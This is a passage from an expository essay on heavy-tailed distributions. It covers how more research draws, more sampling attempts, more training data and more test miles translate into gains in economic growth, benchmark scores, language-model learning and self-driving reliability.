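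- For a Pareto distribution, (m/x)^α = 1/N gives x = m·N^(1/α).
- For an exponential distribution with mean b, e^(−x/b) = 1/N gives x = b·ln N.
- For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the tail falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), which gives x ≈ √(2 ln N).
- For a bounded distribution, x approaches the ceiling. The expected best of N draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is N/(N + 1).

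The expected best grows in the same way. For the Pareto, it follows the formula already given for the largest of n advances, and for the exponential, it is about b·ln N + 0.58b. The formula for the normal is only a rough guide at realistic values of N, giving 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million, while the true expected values are 3.2 and 4.9.

The table gives the median best, which half of all searches exceed.

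| Distribution of values | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Gain | Gain from a billion draws over a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 38 | 1,201 | 32 times | 32 times |
| Lognormal, median 1, σ = 1.5 | 121 | 1,390 | 11.5 times | 6 times |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.3 | 14.2 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Normal, mean 0, σ = 1 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.9993 | 0.9999993 | under 0.1% | practically nil |

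Each thousandfold increase in draws raises the expected best draw by the same proportion only under the Pareto. Doubling the expected best of 1,000 draws takes 4,000 draws in total under the Pareto with α = 2, about 1.8 million under the exponential and about 12 billion under the normal.

As with the sizes of advances, the tail has almost no effect on how often a draw sets a new record. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves that, for any continuous distribution, N·S(best) approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1 as N grows, where S(best) is the probability that a new draw beats the best so far. After N draws, the next one therefore has roughly a 1/N chance of beating the record.

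### How more research can produce steady growth

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) starts from the observation that the yearly number of successful domestic patent applications in the United States had stayed roughly level since the late 1950s, even though industry had come to employ many more scientists and engineers and productivity had kept rising. Models in which each researcher produces inventions at a constant rate could not explain this.

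In Kortum's model, researchers draw production techniques from a distribution that never changes, and they patent a technique only if it beats the best existing one. After N draws, the next has about a 1/N chance of doing so, so the number of patents each year is roughly that year's new draws divided by all past draws. This ratio stays constant if, for example, the total number of draws grows by 4% a year. The number of researchers therefore has to keep rising to keep the yearly number of patents constant.

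Productivity can then grow steadily only if the average patent brings a constant percentage improvement, and Kortum shows that this requires a Pareto tail. Under a Pareto with α above 1, a draw that beats a record of z has an expected value of z·α/(α − 1), which is twice the old record if α = 2. Productivity grows 1/α times as fast as the total number of draws, so with α = 2, 4% growth in draws gives 2% growth in productivity. With an exponential tail, the same 4% would raise productivity by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

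The additional researchers have to come from a growing population, so if the population stops growing, research and productivity in the model eventually stop growing too. With parameters that match actual research spending, industrial research in the model accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997), the article economists usually cite, also lets past research improve the distribution that ideas are drawn from, but only within limits. If these improvements were too strong, patents per researcher would not have fallen.

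*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) instead treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Edison, for example, combined thousands of materials with the rest of his lamp until one worked as a filament. Each success becomes a component for further combinations. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the economics of innovation, works through an example. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, there are 49 new ideas, and the 149 ideas now available form 6,076 untried pairs. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds, but soon there are more than 150 million untried pairs.

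If testing each of those pairs cost $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year. Once there are more possible ideas than we can afford to test, the supply of ideas no longer matters, and progress depends on how fast the resources for testing them grow. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

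Jones combines the two approaches. If a recipe may include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n possible recipes. Jones assumes that researchers assess all of them, that each recipe's productivity is an independent draw, and that n grows exponentially. Raising n from 20 to 40 then raises the number of draws from about a million to about a trillion. With an exponential tail, this makes the best recipe twice as productive, because the best draw grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, which is proportional to n. Productivity therefore grows at the same rate as n, without a heavy tail. With a normal distribution, productivity still grows steadily, but at half the rate of n.

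With a Pareto tail, this kind of search produces explosive growth. If α = 2, going from 20 to 40 ingredients makes the best recipe about 1,000 times better, and going from 40 to 80 makes it another million times better. Even a lognormal tail is too heavy for steady growth. If σ = 1, the same two steps improve the best recipe by factors of about 10 and 24, so the growth rate keeps rising.

| Total number of draws | Exponential tail | Lognormal tail | Pareto tail |
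|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by a fixed amount each year | Growth slows | Growth slows | Growth slows |
| Grows exponentially (Kortum) | Growth slows | Growth slows | Steady growth |
| Grows combinatorially (Jones) | Steady growth | Growth accelerates | Growth explodes |

Income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate for about a century, so a Pareto tail and a truly combinatorial search can't both describe how that growth happened. If the tail is heavy, the number of ideas that people properly assess must have grown far more slowly than the number of possible combinations.

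Jones acknowledges that it may seem implausible for researchers to assess so many recipes. He replies that they can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. According to the essay, growth in Jones's model would slow if each assessment used real resources, because resources grow only exponentially while the number of draws has to grow faster.

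### What patents reveal about the tail

The returns on inventions are very unequal. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations by companies and universities. The top 10% of inventions accounted for between 48% and 93% of total returns across the data sets. The distributions were so skewed that much of the uncertainty about total return remained even in a large portfolio of projects.

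If those returns follow a Pareto distribution, the shares imply an α between about 1.03 and 1.47, and a thousandfold increase in draws would make the best one between 110 and 800 times better. A lognormal with σ between 1.2 and 2.8 gives the same shares, but going from a thousand to a million draws would then make the best one only 7 to 90 times better.

Estimates of the tail also differ. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, used patent citations from the European and American patent offices, a small set of patents on CT scanners, Harvard University's licence revenues, and Dutch and British patent holders' valuations of their own inventions. They used the Hill estimator for most of these. The distributions looked lognormal overall, but they argue that the far tails are heavier than lognormal. They estimate α at about 0.6–1 for financial returns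 and 3–5 for citations.

Under these estimates, a thousandfold increase in draws would make the best idea worth at least 1,000 times as much money, but would give it at most 10 times as many citations. The two results are compatible if financial returns rise roughly as the fifth power of citations. A forecaster who expects AI to find much better ideas therefore needs to specify how "better" is measured.

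Other samples favour the lognormal. For *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997) asked the holders of full-term German patents from the application year 1977 what their inventions were worth. The lognormal fitted these values better than the Pareto did. According to *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, Schankerman reached the same result for French patents from 1969 to 1982 in pharmaceuticals, chemicals, mechanical engineering and electronics, using values inferred from the renewal fees their owners were willing to pay.

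None of these studies measures the distribution in Kortum's model, which covers every idea researchers try, including the failures. Patent offices receive only ideas that someone thought worth protecting, and full-term patents are an even narrower selection. The value of a patent also depends on the size of its market. Cutting the cost of making steel by 1% is worth far more than cutting the cost of making harpsichords by 50%, so patent values could have a very heavy tail even if technical improvements do not.

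Jones uses the number of patents instead. In Kortum's model, steady growth requires a constant number of patents each year, because each patent brings a proportional improvement. With thin tails, the typical proportional improvement shrinks over time, so steady growth requires ever more patents. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with Kortum's model. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Patent law had changed in the meantime, so Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which other economists had identified by comparing the texts of patents. Their yearly number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but very unevenly.

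This is moderately good evidence against Kortum's version of a Pareto tail. It is weaker evidence for a thin tail, because the number of patents also depends on what companies choose to protect.

Research has become less productive per researcher. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) divides the rate of progress in various fields by the number of researchers behind it. Doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

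This finding is consistent with steady growth, though some writers treat it as a sign that progress is about to stall. With any fixed distribution of ideas, a new draw is less and less likely to beat the best existing one, so Kortum and Jones predict that research productivity will fall even while growth stays steady.

The chip figures also show that past growth is a poor guide to a tail. In Kortum's model, α equals the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of the result. An eighteenfold rise in researchers over about 43 years is 6.7% a year, and a doubling of density every two years is 35% a year, so α would be about 0.2. The same ratio for the whole economy is about 3. If the chip figure described a real tail, a thousandfold increase in draws would raise chip density by a factor of 10^15, which is physically absurd.

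### The argument that AI supplies more draws

In Kortum's model, a large increase in research draws raises growth. Suppose the tail is heavy, with α = 2, and the total number of draws has been growing by 4% a year. If AI multiplies the yearly number of new draws by ten, the total rises by 40% in the first year and productivity rises by 18% instead of 2%. With an exponential tail and a million past draws, the same change raises productivity by about 2% instead of 0.3%. Growth rises about ninefold in both cases, but it starts from a much lower rate with the exponential tail.

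The boost also fades unless the number of AI researchers keeps growing. If the yearly number of draws stays at its new level, productivity growth in the Pareto example falls to 13% in the second year and to 4% in the tenth. By the twenty-fourth year it is below the original 2%. A lasting acceleration requires the number of draws to keep growing quickly, which is plausible if companies keep adding computers and running more copies of their models. Better AI may also speed up the development of AI itself, though that depends on further conditions, including the supply of computing power.

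AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind presented in 2025, carries out this kind of search on real problems. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system bases its next proposals on the best versions so far. When DeepMind applied it to more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

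Many of the gains were small in their own units. For multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969. A new scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The number of multiplications cannot fall below some minimum, so the distribution of possible methods is bounded, and the search may already be close to that limit. The scheduling rule is a small technical improvement, but it is worth a lot of money because Google's data centres are so large.

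These results show that machine search can beat long-standing human records when testing is automatic and takes few resources. They are much weaker evidence about the tail in other kinds of research, because DeepMind chose problems that, unlike most research proposals, a program can score.

### Why a million ideas may not be a million draws

All the formulas so far assume independent draws, but proposals from similar models tend to resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Using models from several companies may therefore not add much variety.

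Duplication also limits the search for research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on a single research topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. If idea quality follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the expected best of 4,000 draws is about 4.5 times the expected best of 200. For an exponential distribution, it is only about 1.5 times as high. Duplication therefore does more damage when the tail is heavy, which is also when extra draws are more valuable. Newer models and better prompts may raise the share of distinct ideas above 5%.

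Different ideas can also share weaknesses. If the values are normal and any two have a correlation of ρ, the expected best of N draws is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, a million draws do only as well as about 80 independent ones. Jones leaves correlated recipes to future work but expects the results to hold if the correlation falls quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients. That might be true of recipes, but it seems less likely for a million proposals from one model, which all reflect the same training.

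Someone also has to identify the best idea. A laboratory that generates a million ideas but can test only a thousand, chosen at random, gets the best of that thousand. It can do better by ranking the ideas before testing them, provided the ranking is good. If the ideas' values and predicted scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of r, the expected value of the top-scoring idea is r times that of the best idea, both measured in standard deviations above the average. With r = 0.3 and a million ideas, that is about 1.5 standard deviations, no better than accurately testing nine random ideas and keeping the best.

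Better judgement can therefore help more than having more ideas. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the result to 2.9 standard deviations, while raising the number of ideas from a million to a trillion would lift it only to 2.1. Heavy-tailed errors in the scores make ranking even harder. If the errors have a heavier tail than the values, an extremely high score usually comes from a single large error, by the same single-big-jump principle that applies to sums.

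Early judgements of ideas can be misleading. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Reviewers rated the models' ideas higher before the work began, but afterwards the scores of those ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the advantage disappeared.

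AI may well improve this kind of judgement, and *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* considers whether it could keep the combinatorial search going. The essay describes an argument by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl that no intelligence can search every combination for long. Just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. AI could still speed up progress for a while in fields with too many combinations for people to search but not too many for machines. It could also help researchers find existing knowledge from other fields, which doesn't require searching all the combinations.

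In AI research, testing an idea usually means training a model, which takes compute. A company with enough compute for 1,000 training runs can still do only 1,000, even with a million times as many ideas to test. It can test more ideas on smaller models, but it could miss changes like the Transformer, whose benefits depend on scale. Weitzman's limit on processing ideas therefore applies quite directly to AI laboratories, although a more efficient training method also reduces the compute that later experiments need.

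An idea raises productivity only where people use it, but Kortum's and Jones's models assume that producers use the best technique for each good. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research showing that less productive companies have been falling further behind the leaders, and warns that more ideas may do little for growth if those ideas don't spread.

AI could also propose better ideas on average. If the value of ideas is normally distributed, raising the average by 1.6 standard deviations improves the expected best of 1,000 draws as much as making a million draws would, without any extra tests. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 2, every idea would have to be 32 times as valuable to match a thousandfold increase in draws. If the tail is thin, AI will therefore speed up research mainly by improving the typical proposal, whereas the number of genuinely different ideas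 that a laboratory can test matters much more with a heavy tail.

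## Why average scores rise slowly when difficulty is unequal

A benchmark's average score includes every failure, whereas a laboratory searching for one very good idea can ignore its failures. The average rises only when a model solves problems it used to fail, so the relevant tail is that of problem difficulty. If some problems are extremely hard, the average rises slowly for a very long time, even though the chance of failing any single problem shrinks exponentially.

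Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. If p = 0.01, the chance that the problem is still unsolved is 0.7% after 500 attempts and about 2 in a billion after 2,000.

The average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly if their success rates differ. The table gives the expected share of unsolved problems on three imaginary benchmarks. On each, the model solves half the problems at the first attempt.

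| Success rates of the problems | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10^301 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Crowded near 0 and near 1 | 50% | 18% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

After k attempts, nearly all the problems with success rates well above 1/k have been solved, and most of those with rates well below 1/k have not. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with a rate below 1/k. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), that share is proportional to k^(−b). The exact calculation averages e^(−pk) over the density and gives C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. The evenly spread benchmark has b = 1, and the crowded one has b = 0.5.

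The exponent b is also the tail index of difficulty when difficulty is measured in attempts. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, and the probability that this average exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−b). The hazard rate falls as attempts fail, as it does in the mixed batch of light bulbs. A problem that is still unsolved after k attempts has a chance of about b/k of being solved on the next one. With b = 0.5, that chance is about 1 in 2,000 after a thousand failures.

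The slow rise depends on some problems having success rates arbitrarily close to zero. If no problem has a rate below 0.001, the unsolved share falls exponentially once the number of attempts per problem, k, is well above 1,000.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

In the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues gave language models many attempts at each of several sets of mathematics and coding problems. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds, and averaged it over the problems. The negative logarithm of this average, which measures the shortfall from a perfect score, fell as a power of k. It is 0.105 at an average of 90% and 0.010 at 99%, so near a perfect score it almost equals the share of problems left unsolved.

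Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this result is puzzling, because pass@k for a single problem equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so its shortfall should fall exponentially. They checked Brown's data, in which small open models from the Pythia family attempted 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The shortfall fell exponentially on each problem, while the average shortfall over all 128 followed a power law.

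They then proved that the distribution of success rates accounts for the difference. If the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the negative logarithm of average pass@k falls as k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions, so if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1). This is useful because success rates near zero are very hard to measure directly. A lasting power law in the average lets someone infer how many very hard problems there are without having solved any of them.

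With b = 0.5, four times as many attempts only halve the average shortfall, and a tenfold cut takes a hundred times as many.

The theorem also provides another way to forecast the exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates of the individual problems, including the number of problems with no successes, and derived b from its shape instead of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. When they used all the MATH data, the two methods agreed closely. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the new method had about a tenth of the relative error, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy, but they did not measure that gain on real problems.

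Even a good estimate of b provides little information about problems that the model has never solved. If 10,000 attempts at a problem all fail, its success rate could be 1 in 50,000, so that more attempts would eventually solve it, or it could be exactly zero. If 5% of a benchmark's problems have a rate of zero, average pass@k can't rise above 95%, but a power law fitted at lower scores doesn't show this limit. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution below the smallest measurable rate, which is the usual difficulty in extrapolating a tail.

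The power law may also come partly from how people build benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose problems that vary in difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pursue a striking pattern than a dull one. The exponent describes one model on one set of problems, so the same model could have a different exponent on another set.

### How rare items slow down learning from data

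Much the same mathematics applies to training, with examples in place of attempts. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studied a learner that memorises every item it sees and makes errors only on items it hasn't seen. If item i makes up a fraction θᵢ of the data, the chance that the learner hasn't seen it after n examples is (1 − θᵢ)^n. The expected share of unseen items in new data is the sum of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n over all items. This is the same average as for repeated attempts, except that each item is weighted by how often it occurs.

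If there are m equally common items, the share still unseen after n random draws is about e^(−n/m), which falls exponentially as n grows. Items in real data are rarely equally common. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common. A distribution in which frequency falls as a power of rank is called a Zipf distribution.

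Suppose the frequency of the item with rank r is proportional to r^(−a), with a above 1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies above 1/n, which are those up to a rank of about n^(1/a). The items beyond rank r make up a share of the data proportional to r^(1−a). Substituting n^(1/a) for r gives an unseen share proportional to n^(−(1−1/a)).

| a | Cut in the unseen share from 100 times the data | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
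|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.2 | 2.2 times | 1 million times as much |
| 1.1 | 1.5 times | 100 billion times as much |

At a = 2, the thousand most common items make up over 99.9% of the data, so little is left to learn after them. At a = 1.2, they make up only about 78%, and the rest is spread over an enormous number of rare items that each contribute almost nothing.

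Hutter also found that a power law can arise without a Zipf distribution. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error still falls only as 1/n, because there is always another, rarer item to learn. If the list of items is finite, the error in this model does fall exponentially, but only after the learner has met nearly all of them. Hutter illustrated this with the words in the opening of a book, more than half of which appear only once. A power law fits the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the true error later falls faster because the sample contains a limited number of words. A power law can therefore hold over a long range and then give way to faster progress.

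Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning, and does not know whether the relation between the two exponents holds outside it. The model's largest omission is generalisation. A child who has learned to add does not need to see every sum, and a language model may likewise handle a rare case by combining rules learned from common ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with data generated by several layers of hidden rules. In that setting the learning curve is S-shaped, because the learner improves a great deal once it has enough examples to infer the rules. If much real-world data has this structure, the long tail of rare cases will be less of an obstacle than their number suggests.

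### Whether language models learn in steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended this reasoning from memorised items to skills. They had two facts to reconcile. The loss of language models falls smoothly with size and data, but some particular abilities appear quite suddenly. Their model makes three assumptions:

- Knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and a network has either learned a piece or not.
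- Networks learn the most useful pieces first.
- The frequency with which the pieces are needed falls as a power of their rank.

Each piece then appears abruptly, while the average loss over all pieces falls as a power law. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, the removable part of the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with Hutter's exponent, 1 − 1/a. If each piece takes up a fixed number of parameters, the removable loss falls as a power of model size, with the larger exponent a − 1. At a = 1.4, ten times the data would cut the removable loss by a factor of 1.9, and ten times the parameters would cut it by a factor of 2.5, provided nothing else is in short supply.

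Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. A subtask's frequency was proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at a different point for each, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism works, though they had built the data to have the structure that the model assumes.

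The evidence from real language models was weaker. The team examined the loss on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for seven Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. For the six smallest, the average loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, and the largest did not fit this trend. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts, but for most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such a token requires several skills. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both sudden and gradual improvement are now consistent with it.

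*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model also usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes alternatives, including one in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes. That version gives the same exponent for training steps as for parameters, which seems closer to the published results, but it fails in other ways.

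*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) provides more direct evidence from more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of real text. The researchers recorded the loss on individual tokens throughout training, fitted an S-shaped curve to each, and took the curve's midpoint as the time the model learned the token. For a typical token, the loss stayed on a long plateau, dropped fairly suddenly, and then reached another plateau. The drop for a given token came at about the same point in runs with different random starting values, so the timing depends mainly on the token.

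The learning times had a heavy tail close to a power law. Wang and colleagues combined the distribution of these times with a single average shape for the drops in loss, ignoring all other differences between tokens. This was enough to reproduce how fast the overall loss fell, whether they varied training length, dataset size or model size. It is good evidence that the average loss falls slowly because models learn different tokens at different times, not because each token improves slowly along a power law.

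It doesn't fully confirm the quantization model. An S-shaped curve has one main drop by construction, so the fit captures the largest improvement on a token and smooths over the smaller ones that Michaud and colleagues noticed. A heavy tail of learning times also doesn't prove that rarity causes it, because a common pattern may be hard to learn if it is complicated. The tail also depends partly on the choice of training data. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn, the validation loss fell 11% faster.

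### Open problems with very low success rates

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős contains very hard problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 from a pool of 652 open problems, based on their interest and apparent difficulty. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

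Adamczewski and Bloom describe the first results in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Five models each made one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during that run, an Erdős question from 1931, but doing so cost $405, which was over the limit.

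The team then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Over all attempts it solved 5 of the 68.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every problem had a 7% success rate, the chance of solving a given one six times out of six would be about 1 in 7 million, so the success rates are clearly very unequal. For the 56 unsolved problems, a common rate of 2% would produce 172 failures in a row only about 3% of the time, so the typical rate is probably lower. We can't tell from these data whether it is 1 in 200, 1 in a million or zero.

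The cost per solution rose steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. If the larger figure includes the smaller, Epoch paid about $10,000 for each of the first two solutions and about $67,000 for each of the next three. This comparison is crude because some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again, and the attempts varied in budget and set-up. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude, more hopefully, that spending more produces more solutions, and they call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

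Some of the difficulty comes from the format, because a model may find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on known results that nobody has formalised. Epoch mentions an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model would have a very low success rate on problems like that in this benchmark, even if it could do the mathematics.

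### Unending gains at rising cost

Progress under a power law can be described as either steady or slowing. Because k^(−b) never reaches a floor, more attempts or data always help, and each tenfold increase cuts the shortfall by the same factor. But each equal gain in score takes a multiple of the attempts or data needed for the last one. If a model scores 90% with 100 attempts per problem and b = 0.5, it would need about 400 attempts to reach 95%, 10,000 to reach 99% and a million to reach 99.9%.

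People who expect rapid progress can point out that progress never stops on this curve, and that the average score hides how far the model has advanced, since 10,000 attempts will typically solve problems a hundred times harder, measured in attempts, than 100 attempts will. Sceptics can reply that the last few per cent take far more attempts than all the rest, which matters for the many deployed systems that must handle nearly every case. Both sides are describing the same curve, but they disagree about whether the hardest problem solved or the share left unsolved is the better measure.

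Whether progress over calendar time looks more like an exponential or a power law depends on how fast resources grow. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) warns that calling a learning curve exponential or a power law is meaningless without saying what is on the horizontal axis. If the number of affordable attempts quadruples every year and b = 0.5, the shortfall halves every year, which is exponential decay over time. If the budget stops growing and attempts stop getting cheaper, progress from this source also stops. A score can therefore improve steadily each year while costs rise sharply, and anyone who extrapolates this trend is also forecasting that resources will keep growing.

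### What a better model changes

A better model raises p, the probability of solving a problem on a single attempt, while more attempts only give the model more chances at the same p. The difference is greatest for the hardest problems, including those where p is zero and further attempts are useless.

Standard tests can easily miss an improvement from 1 success in 100,000 attempts to 1 in 1,000, since both rates tend to look like zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low rates by sampling answers until one passed, up to about 100,000 per problem. Small models that seemed unable to do a task succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size. The team used results from its smaller models to predict the code-generation score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within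 0.05% before training it.

Hu and colleagues derive a formula for how success rates grow with model size. A correct answer consists of many tokens, and the model has to get all of them right. If the loss on each token falls as a power of model size N, the success rate is e^(−c/N^g), where c is larger for harder problems and g sets the speed of improvement. If a problem has a success rate of 1 in 100,000, an increase in size that halves c/N^g raises the rate to its square root, about 1 in 316, and halving it again raises the rate to about 1 in 18. The first halving increases the expected number of correct answers as much as making over 300 times as many attempts would. On a problem that the model solves half the time, the same halving only raises the rate to 71%.

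A better model can change the exponent of the average, b, as well as its level. If the model only multiplied every small success rate by ten, the effect would be the same as making ten times as many attempts, and b would stay the same. If it replaced each rate by its square root, b would double, and a shortfall that used to halve with every fourfold increase in attempts would instead fall to a quarter. The formula assumes that all problems improve at the same speed, but Hu and colleagues found that they don't, and that performance on some tasks grew faster than the formula allows.

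The Erdős problems are a recent, though imperfect, example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra had not solved twelve of the 17 in Epoch's tests, and at least five of those twelve must be among the 56 problems on which it had failed every time.

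OpenAI used an unreleased model for that work. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried it on about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and obtained 372 families of results. Engadget reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. If these reports are right, the new model had a substantial chance of succeeding on problems where a slightly older one had failed repeatedly. But OpenAI has not disclosed the compute or the prompt for each problem, and mathematicians were still assessing the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised treating the claims about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them.

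## Rare situations and reliability in real use

A model that proves an open conjecture in one attempt out of four has still proved it, because a proof checker can discard the failed attempts with little effort. In many jobs, a failure can't be discarded. A driver who hits a pedestrian is a bad driver, even after crossing 99 junctions safely. Some writers argue that heavy tails undercut claims about AI capability in this kind of work. A system can master the common situations and look almost finished, but still be unsafe to leave unsupervised because the many rare situations together cause too many failures.

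Self-driving cars are the best test of this argument because engineers applied it to them years ago and the cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

### Why fixing each surprise may not be enough

The argument comes mainly from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. He uses "surprise" to mean a situation the designers didn't think of. The obvious remedy is to drive until a surprise occurs, fix how the car handles it, and keep driving.

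Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 possible surprises, each occurs once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing then reveals each of them about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 possible surprises, each occurs once in 100 billion miles, and the same testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing that 1% increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

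These figures come from the same formula that Hutter's model of learning uses for unseen items. If a surprise occurs once in m miles, the chance that it stays unseen for n miles is about e^(−n/m). The table adds a case in which the frequencies of the surprises are very unequal and follow a Zipf distribution with a = 2, so the second most common surprise occurs a quarter as often as the most common. The calculation assumes that every repair works immediately.

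| Test miles | Miles per surprise, 100 equal hazards | Miles per surprise, 100,000 equal hazards | Miles per surprise, Zipf hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million | 14 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million | 46 million |
| 10 billion | practically unlimited | 1.1 million | 145 million |
| 100 billion | practically unlimited | 2.7 million | 460 million |

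Koopman's 100,000 hazards are all equally rare, so the difficulty comes from their number and not from a heavy tail in the strict sense. The Zipf case is probably closer to real roads. In that case, testing improves the car quickly at first because it finds the most common problems. The first 100 million miles make the car 14 times better, but making it 14 times better again takes about 21 billion miles in total. Someone who extrapolated from the early gains would expect the car to be finished much sooner than it would be.

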